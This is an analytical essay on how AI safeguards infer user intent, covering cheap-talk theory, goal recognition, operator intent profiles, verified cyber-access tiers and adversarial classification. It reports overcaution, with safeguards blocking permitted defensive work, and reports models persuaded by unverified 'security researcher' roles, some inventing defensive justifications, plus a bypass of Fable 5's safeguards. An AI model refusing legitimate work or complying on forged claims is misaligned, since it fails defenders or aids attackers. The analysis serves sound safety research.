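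Researchers can check an estimate of road friction by towing a wheel over the road. Checking a safeguard classifier against annotators is more like asking several people to judge the road's grip from the same photograph the estimator used. The annotators' judgments may be quite good, and a classifier that reproduces them could be useful, but agreement with them does not measure how often the classifier is wrong about the user's intent.

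A little arithmetic shows what is missing. Let a be the share of requests on which the classifier disagrees with the annotators' label, and b the share on which that label is wrong about the user's purpose. With only two possible labels, and as long as a + b is no more than 1, the classifier's error about purpose lies within these limits:

|a − b| ≤ error about purpose ≤ a + b

If a is 10 per cent and b is 20 per cent, the classifier is wrong about purpose in 10 to 30 per cent of cases. Benchmarks measure a, but none of the works above measures b. The weaker form of the sceptic's first premise requires the error to be known under actual conditions of use. Benchmark scores do not establish the size of that error, so they do not show that it is large either.

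### If a label only has to predict harm

A developer might reply that a safeguard exists to prevent harm, so its labels need only pick out the requests whose answers lead to harm, and they could do that without revealing users' reasons for asking.

This reply works for some content. A developer can decide that no member of the public should receive working instructions for a nerve agent and train a classifier to recognise them. The domain attribute is then the content of the answer, which the classifier can observe, and the user's purpose no longer matters.

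With dual-use requests the reply needs evidence of its own. An annotator who decides that a text "could help people plan" a crime is judging a possibility, and none of the works above follows users to find out what they did with the answers. Whether the labels predict harm is an empirical question about two rates:

P(harm | flagged) / P(harm | not flagged)

If this ratio is close to 1, the label has no predictive value, however well annotators agree on it. To estimate it, a developer could take a random sample of requests, record the classifier's labels without acting on them, and trace what happened afterwards. Acting on the labels would spoil the test, because the developer can't observe what a user would have done with a withheld answer. Harm is also rare, so the sample would have to be very large. For the gravest harms, no responsible developer would let flagged requests through for an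 experiment.

Starting from known crimes would be easier. Researchers could collect cases in which the offender's chat history became evidence, run the classifier on those requests, and compare the results with those for other users' requests on the same subjects. Medical researchers study rare diseases in a similar way. The comparison would show whether the classifier flags offenders' requests more often, but it would miss offenders who were never caught, who may also have worded their requests more carefully.

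Researchers can sometimes verify a requester's purpose without waiting for harm. Campbell and colleagues studied cyber defence requests from a competition, all made by legitimate defenders, so each refusal was an error and no annotator had to guess the requester's intent. Measuring misses in the same way would require requests from people known to be attacking. The professional attackers at the competition could supply some, but they attack with permission and may not write as criminals do.

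## What stated reasons, conversation history and deployment setting reveal

A developer often has more to go on than the wording of one request. The user may have given a reason for asking, earlier messages may show what led up to the question, and the setting in which the model runs may narrow down who is using it. Each of these signals is worth its likelihood ratio, calculated among people who sent the same request. If x is the text of the request and s is the extra signal, then:

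posterior odds of malice = prior odds × [P(x | m) / P(x | b)] × [P(s | x, m) / P(s | x, b)]

If malicious and benign users are equally likely to ask how a flaw in server software works, only the accompanying context can change the odds that the user is malicious. A sentence such as "I'm the system administrator here" provides no evidence if both groups add it equally often, and it could even count against the user. Honest people may seldom bother to explain themselves, and if 20 per cent of benign askers and 60 per cent of malicious ones add the sentence, it triples the odds of malice.

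### Reasons that cost nothing to give

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it, whether or not it is true, and the receiver cannot check it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that wants to hire Sally but does not know how able she is. It has a demanding job that suits an able person and an undemanding one that suits a less able person. In the first version, Sally is happy only in the job that suits her, so she tells the truth and the company can believe her. In the second, she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, so she would always claim high ability and the company learns nothing from the claim.

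The apprentice and the burglar who ask about the same lock are like Sally in the second version. Suppose the model explained the lock to anyone who claimed to be a locksmith's apprentice and refused everyone else. The burglar would make the claim too, and the developer would face the same mix of people as before. Wolitzky (2024) states the general result in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides. If the sender always wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions, no equilibrium conveys any information. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The result holds because, if two messages led to different responses, everyone would send the one that got the better response.

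Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can work when the two sides want partly the same thing. Suppose that users' need for technical detail is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The developer wants to match each answer to the user's need, but every user wants 0.1 more detail than they need. Users can't credibly report their exact need, because each would exaggerate a little, but they can credibly say "basic" or "advanced", with the dividing line at 0.3. Users who say "basic" get an answer at 0.15, the average need in their group, and those who say "advanced" get one at 0.65. Someone with a need of exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both answers, and everyone else prefers the answer intended for their group. In general, the dividing line is at ½ − 2b, where b is the extra detail that users want, so once b reaches 0.25 no message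 is credible. A burglar and the developer are in complete conflict, because the burglar wants full instructions and the developer wants to give him none.

A stated reason can be informative if the answer it leads to is useful mainly to people who really have that reason. For example, a user might ask which medicines are dangerous together and say she is looking after her father. The model could respond with a list of warning signs and advice on when to call a doctor. A poisoner would gain little from that answer, so he has little reason to make the same claim.

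Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to doubt one another less, than game theory suggests they should. The likelihood ratio of a respectable reason is therefore probably not exactly 1, but a developer would have to measure it. Some reasons are harder to fake than others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. A user who uploads a signed contract for a penetration test is somewhere in between, and one whose profession somebody has checked is closer to the verifiable end.

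### How models respond to a stated reason

Models often act on reasons that they cannot check. *Let Them Down Easy!* gave nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same queries in three forms: alone, with a benign motivation and with a malicious one. One query asks for classic jokes. In the benign version the user is a humorist collecting them for a light-hearted book, and in the malicious version the user wants jokes to use against particular groups. The researchers kept only the 45 queries for which at least five of six annotators agreed on how to classify the motivations. The models often complied when the motivation was benign and refused in various ways when it was malicious. They also responded differently depending on the motivation when given 440 seemingly harmful queries from another dataset, though they refused more of these throughout.

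A model can reasonably react when a user states a malicious purpose, because benign users seldom have a reason to state one. If the model also becomes more helpful when a user states a benign purpose, malicious users gain a reason to lie.

A study of 480 people by the same researchers gives some evidence about what the two kinds of user want. Each participant tried four chatbots with two queries apiece, which produced 3,840 ratings. For each query, the researchers assigned a benign or malicious motivation and showed a prepared response, which ranged from full help to a flat refusal. Participants then rated the response on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration. The assigned motivation barely affected the ratings. Ratings depended most on whether the response matched the participant's expectations, and people preferred full help whichever motivation they had been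 given. Among the refusals, they were least bothered by partial compliance, meaning general information without usable detail. It lowered positive ratings such as satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

These preferences match the second version of Sally's story, in which both types want the same response. The evidence is weak, though, because the participants were role-playing. The researchers could not confirm that people stayed in role, and someone pretending to want offensive jokes may react differently from someone who really wants them.

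*Let Them Down Easy!* concludes that designers should concentrate on writing better refusals instead of detecting intent. The ratings do not support a conclusion this strong, because they measure how users feel about a response, and a developer has no reason to keep a malicious user satisfied. The paper's own analysis finds that accurate detection of intent would add substantial value by directing refusals at the right people.

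Stated reasons seem to influence some newer models less. *CyberDualEval* (2026) added one of four reasons to 50 cybersecurity tasks: a lab assignment, a job on a security engineering team, a penetration test for a client, or a benchmark of what models can do. GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek changed their behaviour little, although the paper reports that models vary. If the reasons carry no information about a user's intent, a model loses nothing by ignoring them. However, a model that ignores every reason also treats a real penetration tester like a user who gave none.

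*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) found weaker models much easier to persuade. The assigned role of "security researcher" was enough to get help from Nova 2 Lite, Nemotron Super 120B and Gemini 3 Flash. In one set of explanations that models wrote after complying, 69 per cent cited a defensive purpose that the user's prompt had not mentioned. Claude Opus 4.5 apologised after helping and asked for documents proving the user's authorisation. The paper calls such requests a worrying trend because users can easily forge the documents. Phrasing can also matter without any new reason, since *OpenSafeIntent* found that models' behaviour on dual-use prompts is often unstable under slight rewording.

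### Whether judges take context into account

Users usually have good reason to be honest about their circumstances. A person in debt who asks for financial advice wants it to take the debt into account, much as Sally in the first version wants the job that suits her. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) examined how much such information affects whether an answer is safe. They put questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as income, chronic illness and isolation. Another model, o3, then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

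For highly vulnerable clients, the ratings fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when o3 had the profile. For clients with low vulnerability, they stayed the same or rose slightly. In a second study, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question itself, so that the answering model could use them. They chose either the facts that professionals considered most relevant or the facts that 100 regular users per topic said they would be likely to mention. The two lists overlapped heavily. With more facts, the rating for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the rating for a generic user.

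Nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human experts, and Kempermann and colleagues advise caution about the exact numbers. The study is also about who the user is rather than the user's purpose. It still suggests a limit on what a developer can expect from disclosure, because a few true sentences about simulated users with no motive to mislead did not supply everything that mattered for safety.

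A classifier may also receive useful context and not act on it. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges, including three built for that purpose. In the first experiment, they added short explanations of slang or events that a judge might not know. On 194 English prompts that referred to things from after July 2024, the explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06. On a second set, in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, they did not consistently help, and the judges left over 70 per cent of their verdicts unchanged. An unchanged verdict may still be right, because the explanation did not alter the correct label and many judges probably understood the term already.

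The second experiment is more telling because the correct labels did change. One new policy declared any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another was so strict that a question about where to find resources on self-harm would break it. More than 15 per cent of the verdicts on the multilingual prompts should have changed under these policies, but the judges changed only about 5 per cent. They were able to follow the definitions better than this. They changed their verdicts more than twice as often when the researchers kept the definitions but renamed the labels "1" and "2" and left out any mention of safety. Most of them also handled an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The most likely explanation is that training gives a judge a fixed idea of what "unsafe" means, which a written policy does little to change.

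The added context in these experiments explained words and did not mention anyone's purpose, so the results don't show how the judges would treat a stated reason. But a developer who writes an exception for penetration testers into a classifier's policy would still have to test whether the classifier applies it, since the judges that agreed best with human labels did not reliably adapt best.

### How many steps before a goal shows

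The Moscow procurement manager's conversation history was informative because it contained a request for briefings on avoiding trade controls, which a legitimate buyer would have been unlikely to make. It is unclear how long a more careful user could have gone without making such a request.

Researchers in automated planning have a measure for this. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, define the worst-case distinctiveness of a setting as the largest number of steps that an agent can take before its goal becomes clear. They call a path non-distinctive if it could be the beginning of a best route to at least two different goals. Worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd, is the length of the longest such path:

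wcd = max |π|, over all non-distinctive paths π

Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic and one for international flights. Each gate is six steps away, four forward and two to the side. A passenger who turns at once reveals the gate on the first step, but a passenger who first walks straight ahead conceals it for four steps, so the wcd is 4. A barrier directly in front of the entrance reduces the wcd to 0 because everyone then has to turn immediately. Both gates are still six steps away.

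A conversation can have the same structure. Suppose a defender and an intruder each take the shortest route to what they want to know about a server flaw.

| Question | Defender | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How does the flaw work? | How does the flaw work? |
| 2 | How can I tell whether a server has it? | How can I tell whether a server has it? |
| 3 | How do I set up a test server with the flaw? | How do I set up a test server with the flaw? |
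| 4 | Why does my attack fail on the test server? | Why does my attack fail on the test server? |
| 5 | How do I patch all our servers? | How do I find other companies' unpatched servers? |

The wcd is again 4. If one asker in 1,000 is malicious at the start, the share is still one in 1,000 after four answers. Real users would not follow the table exactly. Suppose 60 per cent of intruders ask about other companies' servers at the fifth step, but 0.5 per cent of defenders do too, perhaps to find out how common the flaw still is. The likelihood ratio is then 120, and the probability that a user who asks this is malicious rises to about 11 per cent.

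By that time the intruder may have a working attack. A monitor that detects the goal at the fifth question can prompt an investigation, but the developer cannot take back the first four answers. Safety depends on whether the routes to the harmful and harmless goals separate before the answers become dangerous, and sometimes they never do. Keren and colleagues prove that the number of steps two goals share cannot exceed the length of the shorter of their two best routes. If the harmful goal has the shorter route, the user may reach it before doing anything that distinguishes it from the harmless one. For example, a burglar may need only the first lesson of a locksmith's course, which an apprentice also takes.

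A developer could try to separate the routes earlier, as the barrier does, for instance by asking at the start for the configuration of the server the user wants to protect. A defender would already have one, but an intruder would have to invent it. Keren and colleagues would not allow this change, because it adds a step for every defender and they require every agent's best route to stay as short as before. It also helps only if a plausible configuration is hard to invent.

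The definition assumes that agents take an optimal route, that the outcomes of their actions are certain and that an observer sees everything they do. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) relaxes the first assumption by calculating the measure for agents who plan imperfectly. Someone who wants to hide a goal may plan very well and still take detours, such as asking about patches at the fifth step and about other companies' servers at the ninth. That person's goal may therefore stay hidden for more than four steps. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* relaxes the third assumption and counts the steps until the observed part of the path reveals the goal. A monitor that sees only one conversation misses a purpose spread over several.

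### The operator's purpose and the user's

An organisation that deploys a model for a single job also knows which requests belong to that job. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Microsoft of how much this knowledge helps a classifier. A model extracted an "Intent Profile" for each AI agent from the organisation's policies and the agent's role description and configuration. The profile lists the agent's mission, the tasks, tools and data it may use, and what it must not do. Some requests are impossible to judge without this information. For example, a security agent may properly analyse a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to take control of an agent, but a travel-planning agent should not follow it.

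The classifier had to sort interactions into four classes. Benign requests fit the agent's job, and out-of-scope requests fall outside it without hostile aim. Abusive requests deliberately try to use the agent for something else, and malicious requests are explicitly meant as attacks. The benchmark contains 887 interactions with 35 invented agents. The researchers chose each interaction's class first, then had GPT-5.4 write a text to fit. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with different background information. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the four classes' F1 scores.

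| Background given to the classifier | Macro-F1 | Malicious | Abusive | Out-of-scope | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 41 | 70 | 2 | 60 |
| Raw policies, role and configuration | 45 | 50 | 57 | 8 | 64 |
| Extracted profile | 79 | 72 | 86 | 76 | 82 |

The raw documents added only 2 points to the average. A profile extracted from the same documents added another 34 (95 per cent confidence interval 29.5 to 39). Much of that second gain came from out-of-scope requests, which the classifier had mostly mistaken for benign ones when it had no profile. As with the 13 judges, supplying information was not enough to make a model use it, but here presenting it more clearly helped a great deal.

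The benchmark's design may explain part of the gain. It defines its classes by whether a request fits the agent's profile, so a classifier that receives a profile is given part of what determines the right answer. Copty and colleagues also used AgentDojo, an independent benchmark in which software checks whether an attack on an agent succeeded. There, the probability that a monitor ranked a successful attack above another run rose from 89.7 per cent with the raw configuration to 94.9 per cent with a profile. This improvement was smaller, but there was also less room to improve.

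The "intent" in the profile belongs to the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent and the people who built it. Copty and colleagues treat the user's intent as untrusted, and the classifier checks the user's request against the profile. This works well when a pharmacy chatbot receives a question about tax law. But if a hospital's assistant answers staff questions about medicines, a question about dangerous combinations is in scope even when the nurse asking it intends to poison someone, and a perfect classifier of this kind would label it benign.

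The deployment setting can still be evidence about the user's purpose, because the base rate of harmful intent can differ between settings. Suppose that one in 1,000 members of the public who ask about dangerous combinations has a harmful purpose, compared with one in 100,000 hospital staff who ask the same question. The odds of malice are about 100 times lower in the hospital. This difference comes from the hospital's control over who can log in, which a profile of the assistant's job need not mention. Both figures are invented, and a hospital that wanted to rely on the lower one would need evidence about its own staff, such as past investigations into missing medicines.

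## Verified identity and tiered access

A hospital can control who logs in to its assistant. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic applied the same idea to cybersecurity work by the general public. They check users' identities and give verified users wider permissions. This form of restriction is called verified access.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies tiered access on the grounds that dual-use requests such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" are ambiguous, and that safeguards had long obstructed people working in good faith as a result.

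### The same prompt at different access levels

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how verification changes a model's response to the same request. In one example, a user asks for working code to exploit a published vulnerability in the web software React Server Components. With default settings, GPT‑5.5's safeguards flag the chat, or the model offers something safer, such as a scanner that finds affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit code.

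The user then asks to run a command through the exploit on a live server, and gives only the server's domain name. Trusted Access is not enough for this request, so GPT-5.5 instead suggests checks on systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive variant for users who have passed stronger verification, builds the attack.

The account's status lets a model respond differently to two people who send the same sentence. However, it describes the account holder, and nothing in the second prompt shows who owns the server. OpenAI writes that broader access will require more confidence about the user, the target systems and the authorisation for the work, but an identity check provides that confidence only about the user.

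### Who qualifies, and for which tasks

OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak. Anthropic's counterpart, the Cyber Verification Program, had one level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels. The table combines OpenAI's rules with those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), both as they stood around the start of December.

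| Tier | Who can apply | What the company asks for | Work it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults, organisations, governments | Identity check and physical security key for individuals; details of the organisation and its defensive work for others | Malware analysis, incident response, checking that patches work |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification | Penetration testing, exploit development |
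| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, description of the work, account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also evidence of professional standing, background checks on staff | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems; review in collaboration with the US government | Attacks on systems such as power grids, to test them |

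A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a professional accreditation or recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability. A small firm without either needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a recent redacted report or client reference. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is the closest of these requirements to a check of purpose, but the team is only making a promise about future tests.

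Many safeguards still apply after approval. OpenAI keeps reduced refusals off until someone enables them, and offers them in its newest general models only to Red users. It also forbids dual-use work with malicious intent or without authorisation. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with "stated malicious intent". An approved tester who plans to extort a client would break the rules, but a classifier may be unable to detect the plan if the tester never mentions it.

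Both companies confine verified access to internal work by default, because a verified organisation could otherwise pass the model on to unverified people. Anthropic can separately approve a managed service, in which the organisation's own staff operate the model and customers receive only reviewed results. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also lists reasons for rejecting organisations, including the risk that somebody diverts the capability or an authority compels access to it, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies.

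Anthropic's usual biology safeguards apply in every tier, even to users who have passed its cyber checks. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 described a separate programme for life-science research. Vetted customers would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, while safeguards continued to block help with making weapons.

### What verification establishes

A photo ID and a live selfie connect an account to a person. Company records and an email address at the company's domain connect it, less firmly, to an employer. Applicants can easily misdescribe their work, but a false description now has consequences. Under the terms for OpenAI's enterprise applicants, the answers in the application form become part of the contract. Anthropic keeps data on how approved customers use the model, with some exceptions, to detect misuse. Investigators who find an attack in those records can start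 with the name linked to the account, and Anthropic can withdraw access.

Verification should also lower the base rate of misuse among the people admitted. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because long professional training also instils an ethical code. This is plausible, but murderers are rare in every occupation, so their rarity among doctors doesn't by itself show what training contributes. The argument also supports Red Team Access better than Defense Access, because a passport isn't evidence of training.

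An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Out of a million requests of one kind, 1,000 are malicious. Verified accounts send 40 per cent of the benign requests and 2 per cent of the malicious ones.

| Group | Benign requests | Malicious requests | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Verified | 399,600 | 20 | about 1 in 20,000 |
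| Unverified | 599,400 | 980 | about 1 in 610 |

The verified group is 20 times safer per request than the whole population. The unverified group becomes somewhat riskier because many honest users have left it. A developer might reasonably tighten the safeguards there, though this would disadvantage honest people who can't or won't verify.

A lower rate of misuse does not guarantee less harm, because verified users also get more capable help. If each malicious request from a verified account did 20 times as much damage as it would under the default safeguards, the reduction in expected harm per request would disappear. Programmes would need to estimate both the rate of misuse and the damage per malicious request, and the rate is hard to measure for the reasons given earlier about base rates.

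### An insider and a stolen account

In December 2025, according to the US Department of Justice, two American cybersecurity professionals pleaded guilty to conspiring to extort companies with ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays. One had managed responses to cyberattacks, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. An identity check on either would have returned a correct name and a real employer in the security industry. A request from such a person to test an exploit could match an honest colleague's word for word, and verification would make it look safer. Retained records might help catch the insider later, but they do not reveal the purpose of a request when it arrives.

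When an account is stolen, the original check was right about the owner, but someone else is now using the account. Suppose a programme has 10,000 verified users, one of whom is dishonest, and thieves take over one account in 1,000 each year. In a year, thieves would take over ten accounts, compared with the one held by the dishonest user. A thief also benefits from the owner's good reputation, and investigators who follow the records will initially identify the wrong person.

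This explains why identity verification programmes have so many rules about passwords and keys. OpenAI requires individual members to own a physical security key, which a fake login page cannot copy. Anthropic allows Defense Access customers to use API keys, the secret strings that programs use to log in, only if the keys expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will not allow them at all. These measures can make theft much rarer, but they do not prevent misuse by insiders, who log in with their own valid credentials.

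### Customer checks for DNA and exports

Companies that make DNA to order have dealt with hidden purposes for longer than language model developers have. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might want the same gene. In 2023, the US health department issued voluntary guidance recommending that suppliers verify each customer's identity and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. If an order matches one, the supplier should ask what the DNA is for and look for evidence that the customer is legitimate, such as an institutional affiliation or a publication record.

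The closer check therefore depends on recognising the sequence. In a 2024 test with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The researchers were experts trying to evade screening, and a fragment is far from a working virus, but the test shows that questioning customers carefully achieves little if the orders that should trigger the questions look ordinary. A model provider that relies on a classifier to decide when to verify users has the same weakness.

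Export controls cover both who will have the goods (the end user) and what they will be used for (the end use). The US Bureau of Industry and Security publishes warning signs for exporters, such as a buyer whose business doesn't fit the product or who declines routine installation and training. An exporter who notices one should resolve it before shipping. Deliberately not asking is no defence, as under the Model Penal Code. For some goods the exporter also needs a licence, and officials may visit the buyer before or after delivery.

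Checks on buyers have a mixed record. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators, using a front company and false identities, had bought sensitive military and dual-use equipment from American firms. The sales were largely legal, because few restrictions applied to purchases inside the country. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips to China in 2024. As that wide range indicates, little is known about the rate of evasion. The number of buyers the checks deter is just as uncertain, because those buyers never place an order.

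An inspector can return to a factory to check whether a machine is still there, but can't do the same for an exploit that has been copied. But the provider of a hosted model can see every request an account makes, while a DNA supplier sees only its own orders. The Moscow procurement manager in Anthropic's collection of cases was trying to get around other companies' customer checks, and the manager's requests to Claude contained evidence of this.

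### Nationality as a proxy in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, including Americans.

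The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass got the model to identify software flaws that several less capable models could also find. Two days after the order, 54 security professionals and vendors asked the government to lift it, arguing that it took good tools away from defenders (Poireault, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

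The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. The Commerce Department's letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also ended the licence requirement for "deemed" exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the country. The department acted after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department can reimpose the restrictions.

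Sobhan reports that the administration was concerned about misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere. Nationality is somewhat relevant to that concern because a foreign government may be able to pressure its own citizens, but it is a very weak proxy for a user's purpose. The nationality restriction excluded defenders in almost every country, and it would have admitted both of the Americans who pleaded guilty to extortion. A foreign agency could also work through an American front company or a stolen account.

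### Shut out, refused or gone elsewhere

Honest people have to hand over a lot of information to be verified. Willison (2026) notes that an outside company, Persona, processes OpenAI users' photos of their government ID. Security researchers may worry more about data retention than about the photo, because their prompts can contain unpatched flaws. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт*, a Russian news report that draws on TechCrunch, says some unknown vulnerabilities are worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Anthropic exempts some organisations from retention and plans to let eligible ones store the data in cloud systems they control.

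The process can be quick. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes being flagged during a coding session in September, applying as an individual and getting access. But individuals cannot apply for the higher tiers at either company, however skilled they are. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but says the Red Team reviews are running late.

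Approved users still get refusals. Antipov reports industry complaints that verified users get a full answer to a request one day and a refusal another. Anthropic's help page warns that its systems may block permitted work, so the complaint has some basis, though a handful of reports can't show how common the problem is. In defence of the remaining limits, Anthropic says it wants to stop ransomware and mass data theft without cutting researchers off from dual-use capabilities, and OpenAI says it adjusts access to the applicant's identity, organisation and type of work.

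Some defenders have turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company did this after AI agents broke into its systems in July. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands in the logs, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. A two-day review would have been little use to a team already responding to an intrusion. Hugging Face advises others to prepare an open-weight model in advance, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

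Security vendors, which have products to sell, draw broader conclusions. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) quotes the head of ExtraHop, a threat-detection firm, as saying that defenders need the same freedom to switch models as attackers have. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), from Cisco's research group Talos, argues that attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse, and that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. It also says that changing models delayed Hugging Face's response, though Hugging Face itself emphasises that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

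The case for verification depends on the size of that gap. If a criminal can get equivalent help from a downloaded model, checking the identities of a hosted model's users prevents little harm and still burdens the honest ones. Anthropic argued against the June order in a similar way, pointing out that weaker models could find the same flaws. But it restricts Mythos 5 on the ground that no other model is as good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Identity checks are therefore easier to justify for Mythos 5's most advanced abilities than for routine malware analysis, which GLM-5.2 could already support in July.

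## How signals of malicious purpose weaken when users adapt

People can respond to a measurement in ways that make it less reliable. A driver who learns what an attention monitor checks can satisfy it without watching the road, and a user who learns which requests a model refuses can ask in another way. By contrast, the error measured for a car's rain sensor this year should still hold next year on similar roads, because the sensor has no effect on the rain. The sceptic's third premise is the general rule that no proxy for purpose stays reliable once users know that the system relies on it.

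Economists know a similar rule as Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a pattern found in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The law covers several mechanisms. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will choose some bad ones even if nobody cheats, because height and skill are only partly correlated. In adversarial Goodhart, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also describes, people game the proxy.

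Goodhart's law doesn't specify how quickly proxies collapse, and its phrase "tend to" allows that some survive. Which ones survive depends largely on how hard they are for users to change.

### A spam filter and a spammer

Designers of email filters met this problem early. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled it as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. They pointed out that ordinary methods for drifting data allow the data to change over time, but not in ways that depend on the classifier.

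The designer first trains the filter on unaltered email. For each message that the filter would block, the spammer then looks for the least costly set of changes that would get it through, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. This limits how far the spammer will disguise a message, because one that no longer sells anything is not worth sending. Finally, the designer revises the filter so that, for each innocent-looking message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that message.

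Dalvi and colleagues tried this on email from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows one version of the experiment.

| Filter and email | Spam missed, out of 481 | Legitimate messages blocked, out of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, original spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, altered spam | 481 | 2 |
| Revised filter, altered spam | 93 | 0 |

In another version, the spammer's changes had to roughly preserve each message's meaning. The ordinary filter then missed 408 spam messages and the revised one missed 164, so the revision only partly restored detection.

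The revised filter worked because its designer could predict the spammer's changes. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose, which they admit is unlikely in practice. When they let both sides keep adapting, the contest never reached a stable state. Changes that worked in one round looked suspicious in the next, so the spammer abandoned them, and then they began to work again. Even so, the revised filter beat the ordinary one in every round. Some defences for language models have shown a similar weakness, doing well on fixed tests but much worse against testers who adapted to them.

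### Planning for the response

A designer can also allow for gaming from the start. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which the designer publishes a classifier, knowing that people will then change their features if they gain more than they lose by doing so. Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust defence, since information leaks and outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions.

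Their opening example concerns school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might count books, and parents might respond by buying more. Suppose that a place is worth the price of 100 books to every family, and that the school wants children whose families already own more than 200. If it sets the threshold at 200, every family with more than 100 books will qualify, buying more if necessary. If it sets the threshold at 300, only families that already own more than 200 will meet it, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. The school is leaving a margin, like the engineer who assumes less road friction than estimated, but this margin requires families with between 200 and 300 books to buy more.

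Hardt and colleagues prove that a designer can efficiently find a nearly optimal classifier when each state has a fixed cost level and users incur a cost only by moving to a state with a higher level. For costs in general the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that the cost assumption is unrealistic, because it makes a change between any two states free in at least one direction. Hardt and colleagues' method may still work when the assumed costs are only roughly right. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were inexact.

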